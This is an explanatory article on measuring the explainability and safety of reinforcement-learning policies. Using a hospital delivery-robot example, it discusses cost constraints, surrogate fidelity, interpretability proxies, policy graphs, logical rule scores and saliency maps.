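# Measuring the explainability and safety of reinforcement learning policies

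## Policies, explanations, costs and what makes a measure valid

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Researchers have trained policies that play Go and Atari games, control robots and manage communication networks. Most recent policies are deep neural networks, and a person reading their numerical weights can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do next or why. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty of predicting and verifying an agent's behaviour as a frequent obstacle to real-world use.

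Researchers therefore score policies for explainability, meaning how well people can understand a policy's behaviour, and for safety, meaning how little harm the policy does. Both are hard to observe directly, because understanding is a mental state and a serious accident may be too rare to occur in a test. Researchers often use a proxy instead, which is a related quantity that is easier to compute, and much of the dispute in the field is about how good these proxies are.

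### States, rewards and costs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, called the reward. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. One run from start to finish is an episode. A policy may be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action in each state. Often the agent has only partial information about the state, called an observation. For example, a robot's camera cannot see round a corner.

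The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many researchers discount it by multiplying each reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose a delivery robot carries a parcel along a hospital corridor in episodes of 200 steps. A person is within a metre of the robot on 2 of those steps, and the corridor around it is empty on the other 198. At every step the robot can drive on, veer left, veer right or stop. It receives 10 points for handing over the parcel at the last step and loses 0.01 points per step, so a successful episode has an undiscounted return of 10 − 2 = 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final 10 points are worth about 1.35 at the start and the step penalties total about 0.87, so the same behaviour has a return of about 0.49. Anyone comparing returns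 from two papers therefore has to know whether each paper reports discounted or undiscounted returns.

The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In the empty corridor, the four actions have nearly equal values because a small swerve is easy to correct. When a person is a metre ahead, the values differ more because driving on risks a collision that ends the delivery. States like this, where the choice of action makes a large difference to what follows, are called critical states.

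The robot's reward has no term specifically for people. Its designers could subtract a penalty for each close pass, but a single number would then combine prompt delivery with rudeness or danger, and a large enough delivery bonus would outweigh the penalties for any number of close passes. They could instead define a second signal, the cost, and set a budget for it. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step on which it drives on with a person within a metre, and the hospital sets a budget of 0.1 per episode, or one such step in ten episodes on average. The task is now a constrained Markov decision process, in which the robot must earn as much return as possible while keeping the expected total cost within the budget. One policy pushes past the person on both steps, hits nobody and delivers the parcel. Another waits, makes up the time and delivers the parcel at the same step. Both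 have a return of 8, but the first has a cost of 2, twenty times the budget, and the second has a cost of 0. Cost can also be summarised in ways other than the average total, and these can rank the same policies differently.

The cost signal is a design decision. Under this definition, a robot that speeds past a patient at a distance of 1.1 metres incurs no cost.

### Safety of the policy and safety of the training

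"Safe reinforcement learning" can refer to the finished policy or to the learning that produced it. To score the finished policy, engineers stop the learning, run the policy for many episodes and add up the cost. To score the training, they add up the cost the agent incurred while learning. A robot can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One robot might drive into simulated patients thousands of times, learn from it, and finish training with a policy that stays well within its cost budget. Another might train in a real corridor beside a minder who grabs it whenever someone comes near. It would incur no cost during training, but its policy may not have learned to stop for people when the minder is absent.

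Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an extreme case, offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and never acts in the environment. They consider it especially relevant to healthcare, driving and industrial control, where live trial and error is expensive or risky. This training harms nobody because the agent never acts, so the absence of harm during training is not evidence that the resulting policy is safe. Similar caution applies to a shield, which blocks actions whose computed risk is too high. If the shield stays on after training, engineers need to score the policy and shield together. If they remove it, they need to score the policy again without it.

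### Readable policies, surrogates and added explanations

Researchers use the word "explainable" for objects that need different tests. The simplest is a policy that a person can read. The robot's policy might be a two-line rule: if a person is within a metre, stop; otherwise drive towards the drop-off point. The rule is the policy, so a reader who applies it correctly knows what the robot will do. Readable policies can also be decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions that end in an action), equations or short programs.

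In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith describe a trade-off between performance and transparency: the more complex a model's inner workings, the harder it is to see how it reached its decision. The performance lost by making a policy readable varies, though. Milani and colleagues describe one method that trains a "soft" tree with gradual branches and then converts it into an ordinary tree, with some loss of performance. Another method, CUSTARD, adds tree-building moves to the agent's actions, so that neural networks do the learning but the result is still a decision tree for the original task.

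A surrogate policy is a simpler policy that researchers train to imitate an opaque one. They let the neural network act, record which action it took in each state, and fit a decision tree to the record. VIPER, a well-known method of this type, samples states according to how much the agent would lose by taking the worst action there. For the robot, this would give the 2 steps near a person far more influence on the tree than their 1% share of the episode. Milani and colleagues point out that the tree is still an approximation and "not the original policy". Because it is fitted to states from the recorded runs, it may fail in new ones. If engineers use the tree to predict the network, any mismatch could give them a false belief about the robot. If they replace the network with the tree, the tree becomes a readable policy, and its own return and cost matter instead of its resemblance to the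 network.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works on directly readable policies and 34 on surrogates, half of which are decision trees. The lead of readable policies is weaker than these totals suggest, because 20 of the 54 works concern hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses a sub-task and a low-level policy carries it out, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability. A label such as "go to the lift" makes the choice of sub-task clear, but the way the low-level policy carries it out may remain as opaque as before.

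The remaining option is to keep the opaque policy and add an explanation. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that are supposed to have influenced an action; one common method blurs a patch of the image and measures how much the policy's output changes. A summary shows selected moments, such as those where the gap between the best and the worst action value is largest. Other methods produce a sentence or a video clip. Some systems that produce text learn from explanations people wrote for an agent's actions, and Milani and colleagues warn that the output can be plausible without being grounded in the agent's decision. For example, the robot's display might read "stopping for pedestrian" when the network had reacted to a dark patch on the floor.

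The obvious check on a surrogate is how closely its actions match the original policy's. For a saliency map or a summary, it is whether the highlighted pixels or moments influence the policy. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls both "fidelity". The two are worth separating, because a map has no actions to compare and a decision tree can match a network's actions for different reasons. "Fidelity" is the better word for the match in behaviour, and "faithfulness" for the influence of what an explanation highlights.

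### What makes a measure valid

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can see, and their vocabulary for judging a score applies fairly easily to policies.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the concept it is named after. Suppose a surrogate tree matches the robot's network on all 198 steps in an empty corridor but on neither of the 2 steps near a person. The tree agrees with the network on 99% of steps. That figure is correct, but it is useless as a measure of how well the tree represents the robot's behavior around people.

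Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If an engineer runs the unchanged robot for one batch of episodes on Monday and another on Tuesday, the two average costs should be close. A perfectly reliable score can still be invalid. For example, the faulty tree would score 99% every time it was measured.

Two scores that measure the same concept should also correlate. For example, people who rate the robot's explanations as easy to understand should be better than others at predicting when it will stop. If they aren't, at least one of the scores is measuring something else, or "understanding" covers more than one thing. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between participants' self-rated understanding and their accuracy at identifying an agent's goal.

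Finally, a useful score predicts an outcome that matters. If the score rates an explanation of the robot, the outcome might be how many defective policies a hospital's safety officer catches before release. If it measures cost in the simulator, the outcome might be the number of near-misses in the real corridor. Evidence that a score predicts such outcomes is the most expensive kind to collect, but once a researcher has it, the score's name matters less.

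Researchers disagree about which of these demands an explainability score should meet, and about who should supply the data. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses no human judges. It argues that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on their verdicts rewards persuasiveness, and that human studies take time and money. Qing and colleagues accept that human judgment brings bias, but warn that measures without human feedback may be imprecise about whether an explanation is correct. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object to asking people for opinions. They want researchers to record what people do, and in particular to measure an explanation's actionability, its power to change behaviour. This partly answers the benchmark's objection about persuasiveness. A smooth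 but wrong account of the robot would earn high ratings, but it would also lead people to mispredict the robot, which a behavioural test would detect, although such tests still take time and money.

Researchers disagree about which measures are "subjective" and which are "objective". Qing and colleagues call a person's accuracy in predicting the agent's action subjective because it involves people, whereas Gyevnar and Towers call it objective because anyone can check the prediction against what the agent did. A claim that a method did well on "objective metrics" may therefore mean that nobody looked at the explanations.

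### Evaluation with and without people

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a clearer way to sort evaluations, with three levels defined by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, people who do the real task for a living use the explanation in that task. For example, the hospital's safety officer uses it to decide whether the robot may enter the ward. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the task, such as watching clips of the robot and guessing its next move. Functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher computes a property expected to correlate with interpretability, such as the number of branches in the robot's decision tree. Each step away from the real task lowers the cost, but the result depends more on the assumption that the simplified task or computed property correlates with success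 in the real task. That assumption has to be tested separately.

Published studies do not always fit a single level. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) reports a study with 14 participants, 7 developers of reinforcement learning models and 7 end users of those models. The participants were real users, but their tasks involved a driving simulator with 150 automated vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and combat in the video game StarCraft II. With seven people in each group, such a study can reveal serious problems with an explanation but provides little evidence about small differences between methods. The study by Towers and colleagues, which used the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and 100 participants from a crowdsourcing site, is clearly human-grounded. The fidelity and stability scores of *XRL-Bench* are functionally grounded.

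Three reviews found that most papers do not test explanations with people. Saulières, whose review covers papers up to 2024, places 238 works directly within explainable reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them (23%) ran a user study. Also 55, though not necessarily the same ones, compared their explanations with those of another method. An earlier and much smaller review by Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), which cites that figure, started from over 18,000 papers across explainable AI and reports the much lower share given in its title. The reviews cover different collections of papers with different rules for inclusion, so their percentages do not show a trend.

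Researchers often offer weak evidence in its place. In their survey, Qing and colleagues tabulate how 21 works on self-explanatory agents supported their claims. All 21 reported the agent's return and described the explanation, which the survey itself treats as informal evidence, and 18 offered nothing more. One tested whether users could predict the agent. Return shows only that the policy does its job, and a well-chosen example shows only that its designers can explain it. Even Saulières's count of 55 user studies combines those that asked participants how clear an explanation seemed with those that tested what they could do with it.

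## Size, reading effort and agreement with the original policy

Researchers can roughly estimate how hard a readable policy is to read, without recruiting readers, by counting its parts or timing a computer as it runs the policy. If the policy is a surrogate, they also need to measure how often it picks the same action as the original, because even a short, clear decision tree doesn't help explain the original if it acts differently.

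### Working out one action and reading the whole policy

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out a policy's action from a given state. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that this covers both the effort of calculating a single prediction and the effort of reading the entire model. The reading effort grows with the model's total size.

Explaining one action of a decision tree can take much less reading than checking the whole tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 yes-or-no questions, but each decision uses only 10 of them. A technician who wants to know why a hospital robot stopped this morning needs to read only those 10, while an inspector who wants to know whether the robot would ever drive at a patient may need to read all 1,023. A linear policy computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest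 sum. Every weight enters every decision, so working out one action means reading the whole policy. This is also true of an ordinary neural network, which involves far more arithmetic.

Suppose the robot has four inputs (the distance and direction to the nearest person and to the drop-off point) and its usual four actions. In the table, each threshold, weight, input name or action name counts as one item to read, and each multiplication, addition or comparison counts as one operation.

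| Policy | Items to read | Operations for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree with 8 leaves | 22 | 3 |
| Linear policy | 20 | 35 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 16 units | 420 | 803 |
| Balanced tree with 1,024 leaves | 3,070 | 10 |

The large tree needs about one-eightieth as many operations as the network but has seven times as many items, so whether it is more interpretable depends on which of Lipton's two senses the researcher means. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, similarly concludes from Lipton that size can matter more than the type of model, and that a decision tree with a billion nodes may still be hard to understand.

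### What each proxy counts

The simplest proxies are the number of nodes in a tree, weights in a network or lines in a program. They are easy to reproduce, and between two trees with the same inputs, the one with fewer nodes usually takes less reading. They work less well for comparing different kinds of policy. For example, the linear policy and the small tree in the table have almost the same number of items. A reader can see at once what a threshold of 1 metre in the tree does, but a weight of 0.37 on distance means little until they have multiplied it out and compared four totals.

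Size in bytes can be used to compare all policies, but it depends on the storage format. The network's 420 parameters take up 1,680 bytes at 32 bits each and 3,360 bytes at 64 bits, though a person would find both versions equally unreadable.

Inference time is the time a computer takes to get from a state to an action, and it serves as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand. An average over the states that a policy visits can hide the effort needed in the states that matter most. Suppose the robot's tree takes one question to reach an action when the corridor is empty and six when someone is near. Over an episode with 198 empty steps and 2 steps near a person, the average is 1.05 questions per step, but anyone investigating a near-miss has to work through six.

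Verification time is the time a program needs to prove that a policy has some property in every state of a given region, for example that the robot always stops when a person is within a metre. For a tree, the program can check the leaves that apply in that region one at a time. Networks are harder to verify. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off), so the network behaves like a different linear policy for each pattern of on and off units. There are up to 256 patterns with 8 hidden units and up to about 4.3 billion with the 32 hidden units in the table, although verification programs can usually rule out large groups of patterns together.

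All of these proxies rely on the reader understanding the inputs. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fit decision trees to policies that play Ms. Pac-Man. They trace one decision by hand, in which the tree chooses action 7 because feature 12 is below 14,173.283, feature 4 is below 2,304.729 and feature 2 is below 6,694.608. That takes only three comparisons, an excellent result by any count of operations. But the 16 features come from a neural network that compresses the game's images, so a reader who follows the path correctly still cannot tell whether the agent was avoiding a ghost or going after a pellet. The tree's individual predictions are easy to simulate in Lipton's sense, but the tree explains almost nothing about the game. Counting nodes or operations does not reveal this, because the count would be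 the same if the features were called "distance to nearest ghost" and "pellets on the left".

### Forty thousand distilled policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared about 40,000 policies by size and inference time in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled neural networks that already performed their tasks well, training simpler policies to imitate the networks' choices. Researchers often use distillation because a decision tree is hard to train directly by trial and error, a difficulty that Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) examine in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*.

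The distilled policies were linear policies, decision trees, oblique decision trees and small neural networks. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, such as whether a person is closer than 1 metre. An oblique tree can test a combination of inputs, such as whether the distance to the person is less than the robot's stopping distance. One such test can replace a long series of ordinary ones, but each test is harder to work out.

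Before measuring anything, the researchers "unfolded" every policy by rewriting it as a plain sequence of Python operations. Software normally computes a whole layer of a network with one call to an optimised library, which performs hundreds of multiplications very quickly, while the same computer might run a tree through slower code. Differences in running time would then reflect the software used, whereas a person working through the policy by hand has to do each multiplication in turn. In the unfolded program, every multiplication and comparison is a separate step, so the running time depends much more on the number of steps. File size has a similar problem, since a saved model can include material that isn't used to choose an action.

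Even after unfolding, inference time probably understates how much easier a tree is for a person to work through than a network. Python compares two numbers in about the same time as it multiplies them, but most people can see at a glance that 0.82 is less than 1 and need paper to multiply 0.82 by 0.37. Inference time also doesn't measure the memory a person needs to keep track of all 16 results from one layer of a network before starting on the next.

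Kohler and colleagues report both inference time and size for the unfolded policies. Trees were faster than networks but not always smaller. As the table above shows, a tree can grow by thousands of nodes while the path to any one action gets only a few questions longer. A paper that reports only inference time will therefore tend to favour trees, while one that reports only size may favour a compact network.

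The study also compared the scores with how well the policies performed. Policies that were more interpretable by these proxies did not necessarily earn lower returns, and sometimes they earned higher ones. This is evidence against a general trade-off between performance and transparency like the one Puiutta and Veith described, at least for the tasks in the study. No single policy form gave the best combination of return and interpretability on every task. The paper includes a regression that relates the results to attributes of the environments.

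### What supports the proxies

Kohler and colleagues argue that their method leads to conclusions similar to those of user studies, without the expense of running one. The support for this is weaker than it sounds, because they tested no readers themselves and the earlier user studies they cite concern supervised models, which learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories. A person reading such a model makes one judgement about one case, while a person reading a policy often needs to follow a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A tree can therefore give a clear answer at every step and still be hard to understand as a plan.

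The comparison is also coarse, because the earlier user studies support a preference for some kinds of model over others, such as trees over networks. A proxy can reproduce that order without being a good measure of reading effort. For example, a score of 1 for every tree and 0 for every network would reproduce it perfectly. The studies therefore cannot show whether a tree that runs in half the time is noticeably easier to read than another tree, which is what researchers who publish a new method for training trees usually want to know. Inference time and size also sometimes rank trees and networks differently, so the studies cannot have confirmed both.

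The paper's other check compares the proxies with verification time. Networks that scored as less interpretable took longer to verify, as one would expect from the number of on-and-off patterns. The comparison covers only small ReLU networks, so it doesn't show whether the proxies rank trees correctly against networks. It also compares one kind of computer effort with another, which makes it relevant to engineers who plan to verify a policy formally but at best indirect evidence for anyone who plans to read it.

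*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses language models as a cheap substitute for human readers. It scores a program by having one model explain it and another try to rebuild it from the explanation. For now, size and inference time are most useful for comparing policies with the same form and the same meaningful inputs, since for these it is at least clear why a lower number should mean less work for the reader.

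### Agreement with the original policy

Shrinking a surrogate is easy if nobody checks what it does. The shortest possible tree for the robot has no questions at all and a single leaf that reads "drive on". Researchers therefore report a surrogate's size together with its fidelity, usually the share of sampled states in which it chooses the same action as the original:

fidelity = (sampled states in which both policies choose the same action) ÷ (all sampled states)

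This definition of agreement suits deterministic policies with few possible actions. A stochastic policy that goes left or right with equal probability agrees with an exact copy of itself on only half the steps, so researchers have to compare the action probabilities instead. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, exact matches almost never occur, so the average difference between the two policies' angles is more informative.

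The faulty surrogate from the hospital example, which drives on at the 2 steps near a person where the network stops, has a fidelity of 99%. The tree with no questions also has a fidelity of 99%, because it always drives on. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0 for this tree. Reporting agreement separately for each of the network's actions also reveals the problem, because the surrogate matches 100% of the steps where the network drove on and 0% of those where it stopped.

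How much agreement is enough depends on the purpose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *One way to think about ML transparency* discussed a result from supervised learning in which simple trees matched neural networks on about 85–90% of test examples. The commenter asked how to interpret what the network does on the remaining examples, and whether anyone needs to know. Someone who wants a rough picture of an agent's habits may not need to, but a safety officer would first want to know whether the disagreements are scattered at random or concentrated in situations where people are nearby.

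#### Which states to sample

Fidelity also depends on the states used to measure it. The easiest source is a record of the original policy's own runs. But if the surrogate takes control, its first mistake may lead to a state that the original never visited, unlike any the surrogate was trained or tested on. If the surrogate has an independent 1% chance of a wrong action at each step, the probability that it completes 200 steps without an error is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A surrogate with 99% fidelity can therefore leave the original's path in most episodes.

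DAgger, one of the imitation methods that Kohler and colleagues describe, deals with this by letting the surrogate act during training. The researcher records the action the original policy would have taken in each state the surrogate reaches, adds these examples to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats the process. Fidelity can be measured in a similar way, by running the surrogate and comparing its action with the original policy's at every step.

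The right sample depends on what the surrogate is for. The states that the original robot visits are relevant if a technician will use the surrogate to predict that robot's behavior, but the states that the surrogate itself visits matter more if the hospital will install it in the robot. If a paper gives one fidelity figure without naming the sample, neither the technician nor the hospital can tell whether the figure applies to their use.

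#### Weighting states by what a mistake would cost

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, builds on DAgger. Its weight for a state is the loss from taking the worst action there:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s if the original policy stays in control, and the minimum is over all actions. Kohler and colleagues call this weighting Q-DAgger. VIPER uses the weights for training, but they can also be used for scoring. Weighted fidelity is the total weight of the states in which the policies agree, divided by the total weight of all sampled states.

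Suppose the difference is 0.02 at each step in the empty corridor and 6 at each step near a person, where driving on may cause a collision. The 198 steps in the empty corridor have a total weight of 3.96, and the 2 steps near a person have a total weight of 12. The surrogate that drives on past people agrees with the original policy on steps with a weight of 3.96 out of 15.96, so its weighted fidelity is about 25%, compared with 99% unweighted.

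This weighting is a large improvement, but the weight depends on the value of the worst action, and the surrogate may have chosen a different one. Suppose that near a person, stopping has a value of 7.5, veering left or right 7.3 and driving on 1.5. A surrogate that veers around the person has the same weighted fidelity as one that drives on, 25%, although veering is almost as good as stopping. A more exact score is the value of the original policy's action minus the value of the surrogate's action in each state. With this score, the surrogate that drives on loses 6 at each of the 2 steps, while the one that veers loses 0.2.

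If a researcher collects states from the surrogate's own runs, the expected undiscounted sum of these losses over an episode equals the gap in return between the two policies. This holds only if the action values are correct, and in practice they are the original network's estimates. A network that never learned that people are dangerous will assign a low weight to the states in which they appear, so the weighting would hide the defect that the surrogate was supposed to help someone find.

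### Matching the return without matching the behaviour

Researchers can measure the gap in return without action values by running each policy for many episodes and subtracting the surrogate's average return from the original's. This is a sensible measure of performance for a surrogate that will replace the original, but a weak measure of how closely the two policies resemble each other. The robot that pushes past a person and the one that waits have the same average return, although only the first exceeds its cost budget.

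In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) found a similar separation in an experiment with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The agent sees the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. It succeeds if the pole is still up and the cart is still on the track after 200 steps.

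The researchers explained each trained agent with a policy graph. To build one, a researcher chooses predicates, which are statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "the pole is falling to the left" or "the cart is near the middle". Each combination of predicates that the agent encounters becomes a node. The researcher runs the agent many times (2,000 in this study) and records how often it takes each action at each node and where the action leads. The researcher can then use the graph to answer questions such as "What will you do in this state?" by looking up the most frequent action.

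Earlier work had checked explanations of this kind against sentences written by human experts. Climent and colleagues instead turned the graph into an agent. At every step, the agent looked up the current combination of predicates and took the most frequent action, or used the most similar node if the combination was new. With the ten predicates from the earlier work, it dropped the pole or left the track in a large share of its runs. The researchers suspected that the trained agents had learned to keep the pole leaning but stable while the cart moved, which the ten predicates could not describe. Reading the explanations had not made this missing concept obvious, but once the researchers added two predicates for it, the graph agent began to work.

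They then trained 105 agents, built a graph for each and compared five ways of choosing actions. The original agents succeeded in 78.65% of runs, the graph agents in 78.16%, and agents that acted purely at random in none. Agents that chose at random between the original's action and the graph's action at every step succeeded in 72.95%. This last figure could have been high because the original kept correcting the graph's errors, so the researchers included a control that mixed the original's actions with random ones. It succeeded in only 5.54% of runs, so the original clearly could not make up for just any errors.

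The graphs achieved nearly the same return as the original policy, but often kept the pole up by different movements. All the agents faced the same set of random starts, so the researchers could check whether the original and the graph moved the cart a lot from the same starts. The correlation was only 0.26, where 1 means identical ordering. For the motion of the pole, it was 0.55. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graphs give a rough account of the general strategy but may not explain a particular run accurately.

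Among agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graph agents also diverged from the originals, succeeding in over 80% of runs while the originals stayed below 80%. The researchers take this as a sign that the graphs generalise well, which would please an engineer looking for a good controller. But for someone who wants to understand the original agent, a surrogate that succeeds where the original fails is inaccurate in the cases that most need an explanation.

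### Scoring a set of logical rules

A fidelity figure for the whole policy does not show which parts of the behaviour a surrogate captures. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes four more detailed scores. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples, which here are records of what an agent observed and did. The user supplies the predicates, and a program called ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the agent's choices.

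One test environment is a simulated warehouse in which two agents fetch requested shelves and carry them to a goal. Each agent can move forward, turn left, turn right, or load and unload a shelf. One rule learned from an agent is roughly "turn right if you are carrying a requested shelf and there is a goal at least one cell to the east." The conditions are the rule's body, and the action is its head.

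The activation rate is the share of the steps on which the agent took a given action for which the rules also yield that action:

activation rate of action a = (steps on which the agent took a and the rules yield a) ÷ (steps on which the agent took a)

Statisticians call this kind of measure recall. The denominator contains only the steps on which the agent took the action, so the score does not penalise a rule for applying at other times. The rule "stop, whatever the situation" would have an activation rate of 100% for the robot's stops, although the network stopped on only 2 of the 200 steps. ILASP makes such rules less likely, because each of its examples lists the actions that the agent did not take. The activation rate does not reveal them, so a reader would also need the precision, which is the percentage of the rules' "stop" outputs that match a stop by the robot. The rule that always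 applies has a precision of 1%.

In the warehouse, the activation rate of the full set of rules rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Veronese and colleagues interpret the increase as growing alignment between the rules and the agents' behaviour. They define the rate for a full set of rules as the sum of the rates for the separate actions. If the four rates add up to 30%, none of them can exceed 30%, so the rules reproduce at most 30% of the agent's steps. The rules therefore leave most of the agents' behaviour unexplained, even though each rule is easy to read.

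The rates for separate actions are more informative. The rate for loading grew considerably during training, while those for the movements hardly changed. When the researchers applied the same rules to agents in larger and harder warehouses, most rates fell but the one for loading stayed fairly high. They suggest this is because loading has one clear purpose, whereas an agent can replace a right turn with three left turns. Another possible reason is that the predicates leave out the way the agent is facing. They cover what it is carrying and the direction and distance of shelves, goals and other agents, but unless those directions are relative to its heading, no rule built from them can state properly when to turn. A low activation rate may therefore mean either that the agent behaves inconsistently or that the predicates cannot express its reason for acting, and the score does not show which.

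Feature coverage is the share of all conditions in the rules that mention a given feature. The paper prints ten rules for one warehouse agent, containing 24 conditions if numerical limits on distance are excluded. Ten of these concern what the agent is carrying (42%), eight concern requested shelves (33%), and goals and other agents account for three each (12.5%). In this calculation, a rule that applies once counts as much as one that applies a thousand times. Veronese and colleagues also randomly altered the details of one predicate at a time and measured how far the activation rate fell. It fell most for the agent's load and for requested shelves, the two features with the highest coverage. This confirms that those conditions matter to the rules, but not that they matter to the neural network, because the researchers altered the symbolic descriptions and not the network's inputs.

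The remaining two scores compare one set of rules with another. Both are averages of the same quantity, which is 1 minus the fraction of the sets' combined items that appear in both. For syntactic distance, the items are the bodies of the rules for an action, and the average is over actions. For semantic distance, the items are the actions that the rules yield in a given state, and the average is over states. Suppose one rule stops the robot when a person is within 1 metre and another does so within 1.01 metres. Their syntactic distance is 1, the maximum, because the bodies differ. Their semantic distance is almost 0, because they yield the same action in nearly every state.

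The two warehouse agents showed this pattern. The syntactic distance between their rules did not fall much during training, but the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. An engineer who compared only the wording would have concluded that the agents remained different, even though their rules increasingly recommended the same actions. In a second environment, where two agents defend a target against a third, the defenders' rules ended up nearly as far apart semantically as those of opponents. Veronese and colleagues think the most likely reason is that each defender learned to guard a different place.

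Veronese and colleagues describe these scores as objective and user-independent, which is true in the sense that no participant has to rate anything, and the study included none. But the scores still depend on the person who wrote the predicates. If two engineers studied the same robot running the same network, and only one had a predicate for "person within a metre", that engineer could get a one-line rule for stopping with an activation rate of 100%. The other would get a low rate or a complicated set of conditions about walls and doorways.

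## Testing whether highlighted inputs and moments drive the policy

A surrogate can choose the same actions as a network for different reasons, so researchers use saliency maps and summaries of critical states to identify what the network itself relies on. They test whether these explanations are faithful by changing the highlighted inputs or actions and measuring how much the policy's behaviour or return changes.

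### Making a saliency map by perturbation

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, explained agents that play Atari video games by blurring one small region of the screen at a time. Their agents had an actor, which gives each action a preference score, and a critic, which estimates the future return. For each location, the researchers blended the current frame with a blurred copy so that only the area around that location lost detail. They ran the network on the altered frame and computed:

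actor saliency = ½ × sum over all actions of (change in preference)²

critic saliency = ½ × (change in estimated return)²

They repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down the screen, enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the frame and overlaid it in colour. They chose blurring because an earlier method, which covered a region with a grey square, adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong obscures the ball's exact position without adding a new object to the screen.

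Suppose the robot's network assigns a preference of 3 to stopping, 1 to driving on and 0 to each of the two veers, and that blurring the person swaps the preferences for stopping and driving on. The person's actor saliency is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4. If blurring a ceiling lamp raises all four preferences by 2, the lamp's saliency is ½ × (4 × 2²) = 8, twice the person's. Yet blurring the lamp has no effect on what the robot does, because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between preferences.

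Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to infer agents' strategies. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. This is plausible, but the map alone doesn't confirm it.

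### Restricting the map to one action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) objected that existing maps highlighted features with little bearing on the action they were meant to explain. In one of their examples, the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but the earlier methods highlight it because removing it makes White's position worse whatever White plays. The method of Greydanus and colleagues also highlights a black pawn, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

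Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts by turning the action values in state s into shares that add up to 1. For the action a that the agent chose,

p(s) = e^Q(s, a) ÷ (sum of e^Q(s, b) over all actions b)

If s′ is the state after the perturbation, Δp = p(s) − p(s′) is the share that the chosen action loses. This is close to zero for the white queen, whose removal lowers all the values together. SARFA then computes shares among the other actions only, before and after the perturbation, and measures the difference between them as a Kullback–Leibler divergence D. This is 0 if the shares stay the same and has no upper limit. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low if either is low:

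K = 1 ÷ (1 + D)

saliency = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp)

For the black pawn, D is large and K is therefore small.

In the earlier example, the robot's action values near a person were 7.5 for stopping, 7.3 for each veer and 1.5 for driving on. In a hypothetical test, blurring the person changes only the value of driving on, raising it to 7.6. Blurring a line painted on the floor instead lowers only the value of stopping, by 0.5.

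| Blurred region | Δp | K | Saliency | Saliency if all rewards were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Line on the floor | 0.11 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

SARFA ranks the line above the person because removing the person changes how driving on compares with veering, and K lowers the person's score for that. Anyone who asked why the robot stopped instead of driving on would probably want the person ranked first. The last column shows that the scores also depend on the units of reward. If a robot always takes the highest-valued action, multiplying every reward by ten would not change any of its choices but would make the person almost vanish from the map.

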